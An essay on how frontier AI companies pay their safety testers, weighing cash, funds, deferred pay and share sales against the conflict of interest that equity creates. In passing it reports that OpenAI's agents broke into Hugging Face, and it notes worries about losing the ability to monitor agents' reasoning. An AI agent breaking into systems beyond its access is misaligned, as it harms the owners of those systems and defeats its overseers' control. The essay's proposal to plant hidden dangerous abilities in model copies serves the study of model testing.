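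A company could reward testers directly for finding real dangers. One commenter suggested paying them nothing until someone proves them right, and then giving them a huge prize. Others objected that this would exclude good testers who have no other income, and that testers who are short of money are easier to influence. A tester may also never be able to prove that a warning was right if the company acts on it and prevents the disaster.

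### What cash does about the fear of dismissal

A safety tester paid only a salary can still be fired. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. They alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

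Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that examined the incident. Talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

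OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in their open letter, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It did not publish the evidence. Wiblin considers the original explanations weak and probably a pretext, but mentions newer reporting that the dismissals resulted from an investigation into a leak.

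Outsiders and most of OpenAI's staff can't tell who is right. Wang warned that her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. If they do, even a justified dismissal will make some of them more careful about what they write down.

Paying safety testers only in cash doesn't remove the financial risk of being dismissed, but equity often increases it. Suppose a company grants a tester $600,000 of unvested shares, and their value rises to $2.4 million. If the company dismisses her, she loses all of it, and no new employer is likely to make up the loss, whereas a tester with a high salary can look for another job that pays as well.

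Shares that have already vested have the opposite effect. Someone with $5 million in shares can afford to lose her job, which may make her braver than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. But the same amount in cash would give her that freedom without a stake in the next release.

### Who would take the job for less?

If a company took away testers' equity and gave them nothing in return, many would lose more than half their pay. Some committed testers would stay, but others would move to teams that build models, leaving the company with testers who were unbiased but less able to find problems. Banking regulators had the same worry about risk officers, so most of their rules also require adequate pay.

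Scholl's proposal avoids this by replacing the equity instead of abolishing it, but it is hard to determine how much cash should replace a grant of shares. Suppose that in April 2026 a tester chose $300,000 in cash, while a colleague got $300,000 of Anthropic shares at that month's price of $25.91. By 3 December, the colleague's shares were worth about $1.4 million. Their pay was equal on the day of the grant, and the tester avoided the risk of a crash, but she may still feel underpaid.

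A separate pay scheme also makes it harder for staff to move between teams. An engineer who would otherwise spend two years testing models might refuse if it meant giving up new share grants. The company may then have fewer testers who know how its models are built.

### The executives' larger stake

One objection to removing testers' equity applies even if they shouldn't hold any. Executives hold more equity and have more power, so a company could change every tester's pay and still leave its main conflict of interest in place.

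Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The pledge reduces their conflict of interest but doesn't end it. If Dario Amodei gave away 80 per cent of his $29 billion stake, he would keep $5.8 billion, and a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost him $580 million.

Executives' equity is also harder to remove. Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI policy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In the discussion of Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Scholl suggested that he might be among the ten or so people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as trying to cash out the equity. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's, and that her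 shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect who controlled the company. He added that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to its president, even without the shares.

An executive without equity can still have other financial interests. In 2024, Sam Altman had no stake in OpenAI and a salary of $65,000, but he had at least $2.8 billion invested in more than 400 other companies. Some of these companies had made deals with OpenAI that sharply raised their valuations (Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*).

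All this limits what cash pay for testers can achieve, but it isn't a reason to keep their equity. Executives and directors rely on testers to tell them what a model can do. Even a board with no financial stake will approve a release if the testers play down a danger. When testers report the danger plainly, an executive who goes ahead anyway at least does so knowingly, and there is a record of it.

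A critic of Anthropic's governance has proposed that one of the company's alignment researchers bypass the executives and report regularly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The trust would employ the researcher, so Anthropic couldn't dismiss them, and they would own no equity. The trust would still have to be willing to act on the reports.

### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

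Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that a salary or equity could distort his views. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. Scholl asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity at all.

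In his reply, Carlsmith accepts most of Scholl's argument. He thinks the conflict is real, and that equity can bias a person's judgement or lead someone who sees a danger clearly to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He agrees that refusing the equity would go far towards solving both problems in his own case.

He still decided to accept the equity for now, partly because he could donate the money. He guessed that people who share his broadly altruistic outlook should be glad that some Anthropic staff had accepted theirs, depending on how much they gave and to whom. He also said he wanted financial security, the freedom to choose his work, and money for his family and perhaps children. He said he would keep thinking about it and might give up the equity later.

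Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations 3:1 on up to half of their equity, according to one person who had helped colleagues plan their giving. An employee with $5 million in equity who gave away half could send $10 million to charity, including the match. If those gifts stayed in Anthropic shares, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost her charities $1 million and cost her $250,000 on the shares she kept. An altruistic tester might find the charities' loss harder to ignore than her own.

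The weakness of Carlsmith's plan is that he has to judge later whether the equity is affecting his judgement, and if it is, others may notice before he does. The shares have also risen a great deal, so anyone who put off this decision in 2025 would now have to give up more money.

Carlsmith also separated four questions about what the general policy should be:

| Question | Who goes without equity | Their total pay |
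|---|---|---|
| Should AI companies give nobody equity? | All staff | Cash instead |
| Should they pay safety staff in cash? | Safety staff | About the same as colleagues |
| Failing that, should they pay safety staff less? | Safety staff | Much lower |
| Should safety staff refuse equity voluntarily? | Those who give in to the pressure | Much lower |

Giving nobody equity would cover executives as well as testers. One commenter on Scholl's essay would have felt far more comfortable if no technical or policy staff had equity, but thought this might be too expensive. Scholl proposed paying only safety staff in cash, which is the easiest of the four options to defend.

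Carlsmith pointed out that lower pay would put off people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and he thinks many strong AI researchers are like this. Making refusal voluntary would also leave equity with the testers most likely to be swayed by money, because the most scrupulous would be the ones to give it up. Carlsmith was unsure which norm would be best, but his reasons for keeping his own equity are mostly reasons against an individual sacrifice. They apply much less to a company policy of giving testers the same amount in cash.

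### Hiring for character instead

Anthropic's leaders seem to share some of Scholl's worry, but they have tried to address it through hiring. Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. In the company's culture interview, one applicant was asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue.

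Choosing testers who have decided not to let money sway them could help. Before joining, one Anthropic employee wrote down what would make them quit, and resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A tester who has done this may find it easier to quit or speak up, although nobody else can enforce the promise.

Interviews are a poor way to find such people, because every candidate can guess the right answer and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had truthfully said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They thought the interviewer didn't like that answer.

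## How could a frontier AI company restructure its testers' pay?

A frontier AI company could pay its testers in cash instead of new equity, have a board committee set their pay, and help them sell the shares they already own. For a long-serving tester, selling existing shares matters most. Suppose she receives $600,000 of equity a year and already holds $5 million of shares. If the share price falls by 10 per cent after the company blocks a release, she loses $60,000 on this year's award and $500,000 on her existing shares. Paying the award in cash would prevent only 11 per cent of her total loss.

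Falls of this size happen. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17.1 per cent above their $83 offer price on the first day of trading, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that they closed at $88.30 the next day. That fall of about 9 per cent would have cost the tester more than $450,000. Gulf News attributed that morning's drop to fears that insiders would sell, not to any safety warning.

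### Six ways to pay the $600,000

#### Cash of equal value

The company could pay the tester $900,000 a year in cash, so that blocking a release would not affect her new pay. This published proposal is the easiest design to explain to staff.

The company still has to decide when to pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years, which gives employees a reason to stay. A company could copy this by promising a tester $2.4 million in cash over four years. But then she could lose up to $2.4 million if she were dismissed, so she would have a new reason not to annoy anyone who could get her dismissed. Paying her $50,000 a month avoids this problem, although she could leave more easily.

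Testers will also ask for a raise if their colleagues' shares double in value. If the company always agrees, it ties their pay to the share price again. It could instead match the dollar value of the equity it offers each year's new recruits, which depends more on the labour market than on how much earlier grants have gained.

The main new distortion is that a needless delay doesn't reduce the tester's pay, so she may be a little too willing to ask for another two weeks of testing.

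#### A diversified fund

The company could put the $600,000 into a broad investment fund, and her stake could vest on the same schedule as her colleagues' shares. She would still share in economic growth and have a reason to stay. If her employer's shares made up 2 per cent of the fund, a 10 per cent fall in their price would cost her $1,200.

Her remaining conflict of interest would involve the AI industry as a whole. Before trading opened on the day after Anthropic's listing, Nvidia, CoreWeave, Advanced Micro Devices and Intel were all down at least 2 per cent, Gulf News reports. Suppose AI and chip companies made up 30 per cent of her fund, and she found a danger common to all frontier models. If the news cut those companies' share prices by 10 per cent, she would lose $18,000. A fund that excluded them would avoid most of this loss. This design is hypothetical for AI testers.

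#### Shares worth a fixed amount

A company that wants to save cash could promise a dollar amount and set the number of shares by their price on the day it delivers them. At $100 a share, the tester would get 6,000 shares for her $600,000. At $90, she would get about 6,667. A fall in the share price before delivery costs her nothing, as long as she can sell the shares immediately after she receives them.

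But if she keeps the shares, she gains from a low price on delivery day. Suppose she raises an alarm that pushes the price down to $90, then withdraws it the following week, and the price returns to $100. Her shares are now worth $666,700. The company could prevent most of this gain by using the average price over three months. This design is also hypothetical for testers.

The closest precedent is OpenAI's former limit on how much its investors and employees could earn from their stakes, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. But a cap does not fix the value of a stake, and it can make incentives worse. Weiss shows this in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* with the example of a company worth $100 million that has two equal owners. One owner's payout is capped at $50 million, and the other's has no limit. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value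 to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million.

The owner without a cap would end up with $60 million or $45 million, an average gain of $2.5 million. The owner with the cap would end up with $50 million or $45 million, an average loss of $2.5 million, so he has a financial reason to reject a feature that is good for both the company and the public.

A tester whose payout from $600,000 of shares was capped at that amount would still lose $60,000 if the share price fell by 10 per cent, but she would gain nothing if it rose because customers trusted a safer product. If the shares had already doubled to $1.2 million, a 10 per cent fall would cost her nothing, because they would still be worth more than the cap.

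#### Deferred cash that the company can reduce

The company could pay $400,000 of the award immediately and hold back $200,000 for three years, which would cover much of the time customers use a model. It would cancel some or all of the $200,000 if the tester had concealed a danger or negligently missed one. Banks already cancel deferred pay in this way, a practice called malus, but applying it to AI testers is hypothetical.

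Under this design, a tester loses no pay for blocking a release but could lose a lot for passing a dangerous model, so she will probably raise more false alarms. The design also gives her managers a new way to punish her. After three years she always has $600,000 in deferred pay, and an executive who dislikes her warnings could search her old reports for mistakes and call them negligence to have that money withheld.

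To limit that risk, the company should let only an independent committee cancel the payment. To judge negligence, the committee should ask what a competent tester would have found with the same time and access to the model. Concealment is easier to judge, because the committee can compare the test logs with what the tester reported.

#### Equity that pays only after good outcomes

One participant in the 2024 online debate about testers' pay suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world built AI that was safely making the world much better. A company would need a more precise condition, such as none of its models contributing to a catastrophe within five years.

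Suppose a tester holds a $600,000 award that is cancelled if a model causes a disaster. If her warning blocks the model, the award's value falls to $540,000. If she keeps quiet and the company releases the model, she keeps $600,000 unless the disaster happens. She does better financially by warning if the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. With ordinary shares that would lose half their value in the disaster, that threshold would be 20 per cent. The cancellation condition makes her more willing to warn, but she still has a financial reason to keep quiet about a 5 per cent risk.

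Shares that could be cancelled after an incident also give everyone who holds them a reason to hide incidents. If the condition depends on what happens to the whole world, a single tester has so little influence that her award depends mostly on luck.

#### Ordinary equity with disclosure and recusal

The company could leave testers' equity unchanged and have them disclose their holdings in every report. Anyone with a large stake would recuse herself from the decision. Some directors already recuse themselves. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has said he would do so wherever OpenAI's business might overlap with that of his own AI company, according to a news report cited by Weiss.

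Recusal works when a few people have a conflict and others can replace them, but nearly every tester at an AI company owns shares. If everyone with more than $1 million of shares stepped aside, the company would lose its most experienced testers and leave the judgement to recent recruits. Disclosing testers' holdings is less disruptive, but a reader who learns that a tester owns $5 million of shares still can't tell whether she stopped looking for problems too early.

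The table applies each design to the same tester. Her salary does not change, the company makes up 2 per cent of the diversified fund, and the conditional shares eventually pay out.

| Design | Loss on this year's award | Total loss, including existing shares | Main new distortion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash of equal value | $0 | $500,000 | Needless delays cost her nothing | Published proposal |
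| Diversified fund | $1,200 | $501,200 | A stake in the wider market | Hypothetical |
| Shares worth a fixed amount | $0 | $500,000 | A low price on delivery day brings more shares | Hypothetical |
| Deferred cash with malus | $0 | $500,000 | More false alarms | Bank practice, hypothetical for testers |
| Equity that pays after good outcomes | $60,000 | $560,000 | A reason to hide incidents | Online suggestion |
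| Ordinary equity with disclosure and recusal | $60,000 | $560,000 | Recent recruits make the judgement | Directors' practice, hypothetical for testers |

Cash is probably the best basis for a tester's pay, because the distortion it causes is mild and the company can partly correct it by checking her work. The company could also reasonably defer a small part of her pay, which she would lose only for concealment.

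### The shares a tester already owns

None of the designs protects the tester's existing $5 million. They work much better for a new recruit, who would otherwise receive shares worth $2.4 million over four years if the price stayed constant. The company could convert a current tester's unvested shares to cash at their average price over the previous few months, but she already owns the vested shares, so she would have to sell them or find some other protection.

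#### Selling

Under Anthropic's staged sale rules, an employee with $5 million of shares could sell $500,000 on the first day and, if the price stayed constant, another $1.75 million after the annual results. She would still hold $2.75 million of shares, so a 10 per cent fall would cost her $275,000. To sell those shares she would need a trading plan, which employees can set up only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results, according to Mint.

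A plan with equal monthly sales would give the tester less reason to delay a warning. If she had scheduled all $2.75 million for one day in March, waiting until April to report a danger could save her $275,000. If she had instead scheduled sales of $250,000 a month for eleven months, waiting a month would save her only $25,000.

A company that hasn't listed yet, such as OpenAI, could ask the banks that run its listing to exempt testers from the lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists 23 dates on which more of Anthropic's shares can become available for sale, the last up to a year after the prospectus. The banks would have little reason to fear sales by testers. Forty testers with $5 million each would sell about 2 million shares at $100, compared with the 316 million that Anthropic insiders were free to sell on the first day.

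Until OpenAI goes public, it would have to buy testers' shares itself or let them sell to investors. It should set the price and dates of these sales in advance for all testers, so that no manager can block a sale by a tester who has just given a warning.

#### Hedging and trusts

The tester could instead hedge, for example by buying an option that lets her sell her shares later at today's price. Such an option is expensive if the shares are volatile, and if they are unlisted, she may find nobody to sell her one. If she hedged $8 million of shares while owning only $5 million, she would profit from a blocked release. She could also face insider-trading charges if she bought the option after seeing her own test results.

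The company could provide the hedge itself by guaranteeing her $5 million and keeping any gains or losses. That is nearly the same as buying her shares, so it might as well buy them.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages a tester's shares without telling her what he has done. She knows which shares she put in, so the trust helps only once he may have sold them. He can't sell during a lock-up, so the trust doesn't help until the lock-up ends.

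#### Tax

International Business Times UK points out that employees may owe taxes and have to pay to exercise their options. The exercise cost is small at Anthropic, because the average exercise price was $2.89. At a share price of $100, an employee with a $5 million gain would pay about $150,000 to exercise.

Tax is a bigger obstacle. Assuming tax took 30 per cent of the proceeds, a tester who sold $5 million of shares would have $3.5 million to reinvest. She would have owed much of this tax eventually, so the cost is mostly from paying it years earlier. US tax law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell shares because of a conflict of interest, as long as they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Private employees don't get this relief, but their company could lend them the money for the tax or compensate them for paying it early.

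### Whom to include

The company should define testers by what they do, not by their job titles. A useful criterion is whether someone's judgement could change a test result or the recommendation that goes to executives. That would include people who build and run the tests, people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the managers who edit their reports. An engineer who only maintains the testers' computers could keep her equity.

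Executives who make the release decision also meet this definition. Leaving them out is easier, particularly when they are founders with billions of dollars of shares. A company that does so should say openly that it has insulated the pay of the people who advise on releases, but not the pay of those who decide.

The rules also need to cover other ways a tester could profit from the company's success. Weiss found that OpenAI's profit caps could do little to influence owners who profited in other ways, such as by selling services to the company. A tester without company shares might own shares in the company's main chip supplier, or be married to someone with $10 million of the company's equity. The company could require her to disclose such interests and have someone else check her work on releases that affect those interests.

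### Moving between testing and development

A separate pay scheme shouldn't stop engineers from moving into testing and back. Suppose an engineer received a $2.4 million stock grant a year ago, and $1.8 million is still unvested. When she moves to testing, the company converts the unvested part into $600,000 of cash a year for three years. She then gives up a $1.8 million gain if the share price doubles and avoids a $900,000 loss if it halves.

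An engineer who expects the company to grow would refuse this exchange unless she cared strongly about the work. A premium of 10 per cent, or $180,000, might persuade her. The company should also keep her from testing a model she helped build.

Moves from testing to a product team are harder to handle, because a tester who plans one may want to please her future manager. The company could pay her in cash, with no equity, for a year after she leaves testing. It could also give her remaining reviews to someone else once she applies to transfer. Neither rule can stop her from thinking about a move before she tells anyone.

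### Who should set testers' pay?

Paying a tester in cash won't do much to make her independent if the head of product can reduce her bonus. The Financial Stability Forum wanted boards to oversee the design and operation of the pay system instead of leaving it to the chief executive and management. It considered complete delegation risky because senior executives face many pressures, especially during booms. Executives at frontier AI companies, where revenue can multiply within a year, face many of those pressures.

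A committee of independent directors could set the pay scale, the money available for bonuses and the rules for cancelling deferred pay. The head of testing would still appraise each tester, since the directors don't see the testers' daily work. Product heads could complain about factual errors or missed deadlines, but would have no say in the ratings. The committee should also have to approve any dismissal of a tester.

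The Forum wanted firms to review pay at all levels and check whether the results matched their intentions. A committee could look at whether testers who delayed releases later received smaller raises or fewer promotions than other testers. With only 40 testers, the comparison wouldn't prove much, but the directors could ask about individual cases.

Weiss points out that disinterested directors may have better motives than the company's founders but usually know less about its technology. A director who distrusts the founders may even reject an accurate assurance that a product is safe. For similar reasons, directors can't easily judge whether a tester searched thoroughly or gave up too soon, so the committee should be able to hire outside experts to examine her work.

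A company could remove its testers' equity without removing their vote. Anthropic planned to issue its employees a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. A tester could keep that stock without gaining anything when the share price rises.

### Why accuracy is hard to reward

A company may also want to pay testers for being right, as researchers did with the Gujarat auditors and the Indian loan officers. AI testers' answers are much harder to check, though, partly because serious dangers are rare.

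Suppose one model or major update in 50 has a serious danger, and a tester assesses ten a year. She would encounter a serious danger once every five years on average. If she passed everything without looking, she would still be right 98 per cent of the time. The company would need decades of results to distinguish a tester who catches 90 per cent of dangers from one who catches 60 per cent.

When a tester blocks a release, her managers can't see whether it would have caused harm. They may remember her as the person who stopped their product, even if she prevented a disaster.

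#### Penalties for misses and false alarms

Punishing only the mistakes that come to light would give testers a financial reason to warn about every model. Suppose the company cancels $300,000 of a tester's deferred cash whenever she passes a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, passing it costs her $3,000 on average, while warning about it costs her nothing. If she thinks only of her pay, she will always warn, and executives will soon stop listening.

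The company could add a penalty of $75,000 for false alarms. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, warning becomes the better choice when:

*p* × $300,000 > (1 − *p*) × $75,000

This is true when *p* is above 20 per cent. The false alarms would stop, but she would have a reason to keep quiet about a 15 per cent chance of disaster, just as she did with ordinary shares. The company would also have to know which alarms were false, and it usually doesn't know this for a blocked model.

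#### Creating cases with known answers

A company could instead create tests whose answers it already knows. A separate team would train some copies of a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, then give testers a mix of altered and ordinary copies without saying which were which. Over 20 tests, half of them on altered copies, a tester who catches 90 per cent of the dangerous abilities would find nine on average, and one who catches 60 per cent would find six. The company could use the ordinary copies to measure how often each tester raised false alarms.

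The tester could also give a probability instead of a pass or fail. Under a common scoring rule, her penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the danger is there and 0 if it isn't. If she believes the chance is 20 per cent and reports 20 per cent, her average penalty is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

The average penalty rises to about 0.18 if she reports 5 per cent to please her manager, and to 0.25 if she exaggerates and reports 50 per cent. But with $10,000 at stake in each test, she earns only $225 more on average by reporting 20 per cent than by reporting 5 per cent, so the scores would be more useful for finding out which testers are well calibrated than for motivating them.

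Planted dangers may be easier to find than real ones, and a tester who recognises an exercise may work harder on it than on a real release. The company should therefore also have a second expert repeat a random sample of her real assessments, though both might miss the same dangers. Because these measures are imperfect, an accuracy bonus should stay small, perhaps $60,000 of the $600,000.

### What it would cost

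In the 2024 debate, one participant calculated that replacing equity with cash for a thousand engineers and researchers would cost an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff worked on evaluations.

Suppose the new pay scheme covers 40 people. Replacing $600,000 of equity for each of them would cost $24 million a year in cash. A 15 per cent premium to compensate them for losing the equity's potential growth would add $3.6 million. Hiring four more testers at $900,000 each, to plant dangers and repeat assessments, would add another $3.6 million, bringing the total to $31.2 million a year. Covering 100 people on the same terms, with proportionally more extra testers, would cost $78 million a year.

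Only $7.2 million of this is a new cost to shareholders, because the $24 million replaces shares that would otherwise have diluted their stakes.

Anthropic could easily afford the scheme. The company recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay expense in the first half of 2026, NDTV Profit reports, while the equity that the scheme would replace for the 40 testers comes to $12 million over six months. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's revenue over the previous twelve months at $6.6 million per employee, so the revenue from fewer than five average employees would cover the whole scheme.

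If each tester held $5 million in shares, buying those shares would be a one-time cost of $200 million. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and would receive $200 million worth of shares in return. A young company that can barely pay for computing power would find both steps much harder.

Companies still have a small accounting reason to prefer equity. Gulf News reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but a profit of $2.46 billion on an adjusted operating measure that leaves out stock-based pay. Moving $24 million a year in pay from shares to cash would reduce that adjusted profit by $6 million a quarter, or about 0.2 per cent, even though shareholders would be no worse off.

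### What pay can't repair

Weiss points out that unsafe products can result from poor knowledge or skill as well as from conflicts of interest. Even a tester with neutral pay may not know how to find the danger.

The tester may also have too little time. If each week of testing gives her a 40 per cent chance of finding a particular danger, three weeks give her a 78 per cent chance. If the product team delivers the model late and she has only one week, she will probably miss the danger, however the company pays her. A minimum testing period that starts when she receives the final model would help more than changing her bonus.

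A tester who finds a danger still needs the authority to make the company respond. Otherwise, a manager can call her results preliminary, ask for one more test, and release the model while she runs it. The company could give the head of testing the right to pause a release until the board has seen the results, and require any executive who overrules a warning to record the reasons.

The board may come under pressure too. Weiss argues that investors and suppliers can influence even disinterested directors because the company needs the money and computing power they provide. Directors may give in if they think the company would otherwise fail. Competition adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own. Its directors could therefore believe a tester's warning, respect her independence, and still approve the release because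 they expect a competitor to launch a similar model the following month.
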